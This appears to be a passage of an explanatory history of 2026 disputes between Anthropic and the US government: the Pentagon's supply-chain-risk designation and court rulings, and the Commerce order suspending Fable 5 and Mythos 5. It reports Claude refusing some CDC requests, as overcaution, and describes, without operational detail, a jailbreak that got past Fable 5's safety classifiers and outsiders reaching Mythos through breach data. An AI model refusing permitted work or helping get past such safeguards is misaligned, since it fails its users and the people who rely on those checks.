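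Competition with China was a real concern, and many people at these companies sincerely believed that democracies needed the technology. The companies also stood to gain from a growing market, and the evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Employees clearly had less influence than in 2018. Google fired about 50 people in April 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

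By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The full amount would have been less than a thousandth of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. A company could have given up this money fairly easily, but it would also have lost influence in Washington and perhaps larger contracts later. Having four suppliers made the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them.

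Anthropic's terms still excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both exclusions were stricter than the government's rules. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a review, and no statute clearly forbids the kind of analysis that identified the woman at the law firm.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to end such exclusions with three coordinated memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" agenda. In his AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, or by 8 July. This language, the "all lawful uses" clause, lets the military use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that could waive any non-statutory requirement slowing the delivery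 of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, so if the board's authority is that broad, it could waive the weapons review too.

One can reasonably argue for the clause on the grounds that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and that a commander shouldn't discover during an operation that a supplier objects to it. But this argument depends on Congress and the courts having already decided which uses are acceptable. For autonomous weapons and purchased data, they had left most of those decisions to the agencies that wanted to use the AI. Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions, and by the end of February the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk", according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*.

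## February to December 2026: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US military had used Claude since 2024 without recording any concern that Anthropic might endanger its supply chain. It designated the company a supply chain risk within days of Anthropic's refusal to accept the "all lawful uses" clause. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier from defence systems and contracts. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called its use against Anthropic unprecedented.

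The most detailed account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin went through the two sides' emails and found most of the facts undisputed.

### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

Anthropic offered national security agencies Claude Gov, a version of Claude, on looser terms than its commercial customers got. The agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), develop weapons. The terms had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

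These two limits existed only in the contract. Once it had delivered a model, Anthropic could not see the military's requests, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an officer had used Claude to track thousands of protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. It could then have complained that the Pentagon had broken the contract.

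In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

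Anthropic's argument about weapons concerns its product, which it knows better than its customers do, though the evidence came from its own testing. Its argument about surveillance is largely a judgement about what the law should forbid. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it might well have kept them even if Claude had been perfectly reliable.

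Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic also gave officials some reason to worry. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, since it allowed for exceptions, but to an officer it must have sounded like having to phone a company during a battle for permission to continue.

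Michael's other complaint was about an Anthropic executive who, while talking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. RedState noted that press reports Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

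### The ultimatum and the orders

On 24 February Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Hegseth did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. He demanded that Anthropic accept the clause by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

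Anthropic could have obeyed such an order without much work, because the limits were in the contract and removing them would not have required retraining Claude. Hegseth never issued the order, so no court has decided whether the Act would allow it. But his threat to issue it made his other threat less convincing, because a government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying its armed forces. Lin later treated the two threats as inconsistent.

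Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for this part of his order. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department also told Lin's court that the Pentagon's contractors could keep using Claude in their work for other customers.

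The formal risk assessment came after the announcement. Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation papers on Tuesday. Under the Pentagon's rules for one of the two laws Hegseth used, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk.

On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Amodei again about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The same day, The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. The leak can't have helped, and the two sides did not reach a deal.

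### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It estimated that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner had already replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

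The government did not rebut these estimates in Lin's court, but the judges in Washington gave the danger less weight. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude during the case, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. Amodei had said publicly that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store.

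On 26 March, less than a month after Trump's order, Lin had suspended the measures challenged in her court, so nobody knows how much damage they would have done. The investors who valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion in November evidently did not expect the dispute to ruin it.

Still, when Amodei refused, he had known for two days what Hegseth intended to do. Anthropic was risking a contract worth up to $200 million and probably a lot of other business. Taking that risk knowingly is better evidence of its motives than a decision whose losses become clear only later. But Amodei may also have expected the refusal to please customers and employees.

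### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Lin reviewed one designation, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced online. Challenges to the other designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
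| How | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

According to Lawfare, Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. Lin read it as a law against covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She thought Congress's limits on the secretary's power would mean nothing if he could treat a supplier as an adversary for asking hard questions or bargaining stubbornly. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, although the law required him to. The Pentagon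 could, for instance, have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing rules.

Lin then ruled that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She relied heavily on statements by Hegseth, who had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael, who had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. She set the designation aside and granted an injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

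The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a broader law, section 4713. In their view, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that section 4713 concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority saw no conflict with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that section requires an adversary and section 4713 does not.

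This reading of "manipulate" is defensible, since people also use the word for harmless adjustments. But every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading nearly all of them meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, though courts defer to him on national security. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

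The majority's reasoning also does not closely match the original dispute, which was about two contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied instead on how Anthropic trained Claude, on Anthropic's ability in theory to supply updates, and on Claude's reported refusals of government requests.

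In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The court record also showed that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before installing it. However, Anthropic does train Claude Gov to follow certain values, so a customer could reasonably worry about unexpected refusals.

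By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly train a future model to misbehave. It accepted in Lin's court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose workings outsiders can't inspect, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

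Lin saw this as the weakness of the government's case. If every model is a black box, that doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out one supplier, and officials had said they distrusted Anthropic partly because of its public statements. Katsas and Rao drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing they suggested AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier could be enough. If the Pentagon can't inspect a model, it has to rely on the company that made it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported that in the final opinion the majority gave weight to the executive's question about the overseas operation, a question that had alarmed both the Pentagon and its contractor.

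Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach". Trump appointed both judges in the majority and President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the disagreement was among Republican appointees.

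Lin has the better argument about why the government acted, because she could compare its explanation with what officials said and did that week. The majority is more convincing about buying software, since a customer shouldn't need proof of sabotage before it changes supplier. But besides ending a purchase, the designation barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

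The two rulings leave Anthropic with part of its government business. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Under Lin's ruling, most other agencies can't carry out Trump's order to drop Claude, though they can still end their contracts lawfully. Her injunction does not affect the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, although Asianet Newsable wrote that the injunction kept the ban lifted.

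On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the panel's ruling may not be final.

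### What the rivals accepted

The Pentagon did not have to wait for a replacement. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and Axios reported that other developers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but claimed to have kept limits against using them for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said that it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of their safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff.

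The contract language OpenAI published was weaker on weapons than this summary suggests. It barred using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. But Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the secretary can rewrite it. OpenAI's contract would probably allow a weapon that passed the Pentagon's review, while Anthropic's terms would still have excluded it.

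OpenAI got stronger terms on surveillance. A few days later, after criticism from its staff and the public, it announced an amendment that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. Using OpenAI's models to trace a woman through purchased location records would apparently break this term. The word "intentional" leaves some room for such tracking, since an agency could say it was looking for someone else.

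The amendment makes the Pentagon's position harder to understand, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic over two limits and then accepted something close to one of them from its competitor OpenAI. Officials may have preferred OpenAI's wording, which stayed nearer to existing law, or may have trusted OpenAI more. They may also have wanted to punish Anthropic, which is roughly what Lin concluded.

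xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems shortly before the deadline, and is not known to have asked for any exceptions. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a product is intended for is weaker than a ban, and "appropriate" is again the Pentagon's own undefined word.

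In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Microsoft is not publicly known to have obtained a limit of its own, although it had backed Anthropic in the Californian court. Some OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic in briefs they filed in a personal capacity.

### Claude in the war with Iran

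The military kept using Claude during the phase-out. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the campaign. According to The Washington Post, Claude was used inside Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, where it helped propose hundreds of targets and rank them by importance. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the facts in the court records.

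If the reports are right, this use broke neither of Anthropic's limits. Claude suggested targets and people approved the strikes, however briefly they considered each one. The company's refusal to support autonomous weapons therefore did not affect suggesting targets, one of the most valuable things a language model can do for an army at war.

The war also influenced the litigation. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, saying it did not want to make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor" during a conflict. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon itself was demanding up to six more months of service. The Pentagon's need for time to switch partly explains this, but it would be unusual to keep using a suspected saboteur's services for that long during a war. Meanwhile, other officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newest model,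 Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

### What Congress did

Section 3252 gives Congress a small part in these decisions. The secretary must tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's six identical letters omitted this explanation. The government argued that the omission was harmless, partly because Congress had not asked for more information. Lin replied that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper one. Just Security had urged members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon to take the possible abuse of this power seriously.

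Shortly before the deadline, senior senators from both parties who dealt with defence policy and spending reportedly asked the two sides to keep negotiating, but the senators had no formal means of making them do so. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions closely resemble the terms Anthropic had refused to drop.

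The annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes, was an obvious place for such limits. Congress had used the bill for 2011 to enact section 3252 and the bill for 2025 to enact its statement on human control of nuclear decisions. But it had enacted neither of Anthropic's limits when the two courts ruled, so the judges had to decide the dispute under laws about buying equipment and, in Lin's case, free speech. Neither court was asked whether the military should be allowed to build an autonomous weapon or analyse a million Americans' data.

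### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the Pentagon's position. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how the country fights, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

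This is a serious argument, and the December meeting supports it, since the military should not have to get a supplier's permission during an operation.

However, Anthropic could not stop an operation, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The Pentagon had others who would accept its terms, so it could have kept full control of its operations by ending the contract. Democratic accountability doesn't explain why officials also needed to tell the Department of Health to stop using Claude, or an army supplier to stop using it in its own office. The clause also came from an appointed secretary, and Congress had not voted on either use.

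Anthropic's supporters start from a company's ordinary freedom to decide what it will sell and for what purpose. A manufacturer that knows its helicopter is unsafe in sandstorms should say so, and may refuse to sell it for that use. Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare is similar, and the Pentagon would have been unwise to ignore it. His objection to mass surveillance is more like a printer's refusal to print a pamphlet. Anthropic doesn't need special expertise to refuse, but it has no better claim than anyone else to decide for the country.

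A refusal by one supplier also achieves less than it seems to. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a future autonomous weapon, but it could not stop the weapon from being built, and it could not have checked whether the military was keeping to its terms. The refusal probably had more effect through the publicity. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance term under public pressure, and there would have been little of that pressure if Anthropic had quietly signed. Slotkin's bill followed within weeks. If that is right, the publicity was the most useful result of Anthropic's refusal, and the government threatened it by trying to make an example of the company.

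Both arguments would matter less if Congress set the limits. Its members are elected, which answers the Pentagon's objection to letting a company decide. A statute would also bind every agency and cover every supplier's model, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by switching suppliers. The clause allowing "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, so the companies that signed it would have agreed to those limits too.

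Congress had not set its own limits, though, and might choose weaker ones than Anthropic's, or none. Anthropic would still have to decide whether to supply Claude for legal uses that it considered unsafe. Someone would also have to check what the military did on classified networks, which neither Anthropic nor the public can see. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees have access to them, but they would need staff who can tell from a system's records whether an officer chose a target or merely approved the one the model ranked first.

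## April to June 2026: one model withheld by its maker, others withdrawn by government order

In April 2026, while its dispute with the Pentagon was in the courts, Anthropic announced a model it had finished but would not sell to the public. In June it released two successors, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign user. Both Anthropic in April and the administration in June worried that a model good at finding flaws in software could help people break into computers.

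### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that the model's security skills came from its programming skills, since a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its flaws. The company reported that it had already used the model to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic also called the model "strikingly capable" of exploiting flaws, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

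Defenders and attackers can both use such a list of flaws, but defenders need longer. They have to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without the fix. Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. The project began with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorganChase, and added more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

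Anthropic chose the recipients. The choices were sensible, because a large share of the world's software depends on the recipients, but Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's investors and suppliers. A hospital or small software company that wanted access could ask only Anthropic.

Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, though there was a lot of it. The company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling. InfoQ (2026) reported that by June Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Attackers could not exploit all of these issues, but the numbers are evidence that Anthropic had not invented the danger.

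In April, outsiders got around the restriction and accessed the model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes its plan to develop new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, so that it could eventually offer models of this class to everyone. Willison, who was not among the chosen users, thought this a reasonable trade-off. About two months later, on 9 June, the public got Claude Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class.

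### Danger or expense

Anthropic might also have held the model back because it was too expensive to serve to millions of people. It charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists much lower prices for later models. The last column shows the price of a job that involves reading a million tokens and writing 100,000.

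| Model | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $37.50 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $15 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $12 |

These prices are consistent with the first model being hard to serve widely, though prices don't directly measure costs. In July, Anthropic also let many subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 before charging them extra, which suggests it had little computing capacity to spare.

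Anthropic offered free use of the model to people who repair software. The model's expense doesn't explain that choice, because Anthropic could have sold it at $125 to anyone willing to pay, and the price would have kept demand down.

The June releases are better evidence of why Anthropic restricts its models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for approved defenders. In September it still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then its restrictions clearly depended on what the models could do. Danger was probably the main reason in April too, though expense may have made the decision easier, because a model that is expensive to run is less profitable to sell.

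Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing, since Anthropic called a model too dangerous to release and sold a version of it two months later. The timing looks convenient, but Anthropic had said in April that it would build safeguards before a wider release, and it reported doubling the number of people working on them in the month before Fable 5 came out.

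### Three days on the market

Fable 5's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. To create a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got past a classifier might reach only harmless material.

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military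 intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

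Americans could lawfully have gone on using both models, but they lost access too:

1. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough.
2. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not tell a French engineer in Chicago from the American at the next desk.
3. Many people reached the models through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the rule could apply to any internal tool or automated agent that passed on a foreign employee's request.
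4. Mistakes could be crimes. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from Bloomberg. If a million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5 and a hurried check had caught 99 percent of them, 10,000 would still have got through.
5. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not keep the models running while it built a better check. It switched them off for everyone within hours and left its older models available.

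Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while the company's foreign engineers would have lost access to the model they needed to fix.

### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. It normally publishes its rules, but it can also privately notify a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. It has regularly sent these "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letters were familiar, but nobody had seen one used so broadly.

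Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compared the letter with the regulations and the statute behind them. The letter fits them badly in several places.

| Provision | What it covers | How Commerce used it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 C.F.R. 744.22 | Military intelligence use by certain countries, such as China and Russia | Licence for every foreign national, everywhere | Most foreigners have nothing to do with those countries' intelligence services |
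| 15 C.F.R. 734.13 | Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" | Licence for access to the models | Users receive answers but never see the weights or the code |
| 50 U.S.C. 4817 | Interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | Control on two named models | The statute also provides for consultation between agencies and public notice, and it is unclear whether Commerce did either |

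Lutnick's best answer on the first point is that he was worried about diversion. He wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries. A spy could use an account opened in Canada, so this worry could justify a control wider than those countries, but it hardly explains one that covers the whole world.

Commerce could answer the second point by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on deemed exports, even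 though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with enough work.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. He thought it was clearest for the model's weights, which some of Anthropic's foreign employees could handle directly. Individual answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled product, such as a tool for cyberattacks. But he doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, and pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

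The order was therefore probably legally sound for employees who could copy the weights, but doubtful for someone typing a question into Fable 5. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Any plaintiff would have struggled, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency.

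Commerce did not publish Lutnick's letter, but Bloomberg did four days later, and it did not mention cybersecurity. The department is not known to have published any tests of its own or the conditions for lifting the order. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked who had evaluated the model, whether rival models had the same abilities and who would decide when access could return. They requested answers by 26 June, and no public reply is known.

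### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that made it possible to operate a cyberweapon, and that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5. He said Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Sacks was reporting what he believed after conversations with people in and out of government, so his account is partly second-hand.

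Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, known flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, it added that less capable models could find the same flaws. It also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

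These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amodei may well have declined to withdraw Fable 5 because he thought the weakness was trivial. Anthropic and the government disagree mainly about how much an attacker would have gained, and Anthropic has the better evidence. It named the models it had compared, some of which anyone could try, while the government published nothing. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had its best product at stake.

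Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness that could hurt the company. But a real weakness does not necessarily justify a worldwide shutdown, and Amazon has not said publicly that this one did.

Semafor reported another possible motive. According to its unnamed source, the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Such a suspicion would fit the letter's concern with foreign intelligence better than a jailbreak does. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

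On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. The number later passed 100, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The group argued that the jailbreak had unlocked only ordinary defensive work, and that programmers needed such models to fix software before adversaries attacked it.

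The signatories also called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and listed among the alternatives a Chinese open model that Lutnick's order could not restrict. Their argument helped Anthropic in June but fits poorly with its decision in April, which assumed that Mythos Preview could do things other models couldn't. Rivals may have improved in those two months, or Anthropic may have overestimated its lead. On 30 June, Anthropic still maintained that Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model.

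### How access returned

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, letting Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable for longer.

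On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to hunt for security weaknesses and fix them, to help write standards for later models and to tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give federal testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and to lend the testers staff and a significant amount of computing power.

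Some of what Anthropic offered extended work it had done with the government for nearly two years, and it never accepted that the weakness was serious. Still, it gave up more than its own view of the facts required. A company that considers a flaw minor would not normally offer computers and engineers to its opponent in the dispute, but Anthropic's best model had been switched off.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. Such a scale might have shortened the argument in June, because the government could have said which score it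 disputed.

### What followed the order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary review of new models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaimed any power to require licences. On 12 June, Lutnick used a different law to require a licence for Fable 5.

On 25 June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected to release the model in stages but not to need the government's approval for each customer. OpenAI said the arrangement should not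 become the long-term default. Its announcement described the arrangement more mildly, as telling the government which partners were taking part.

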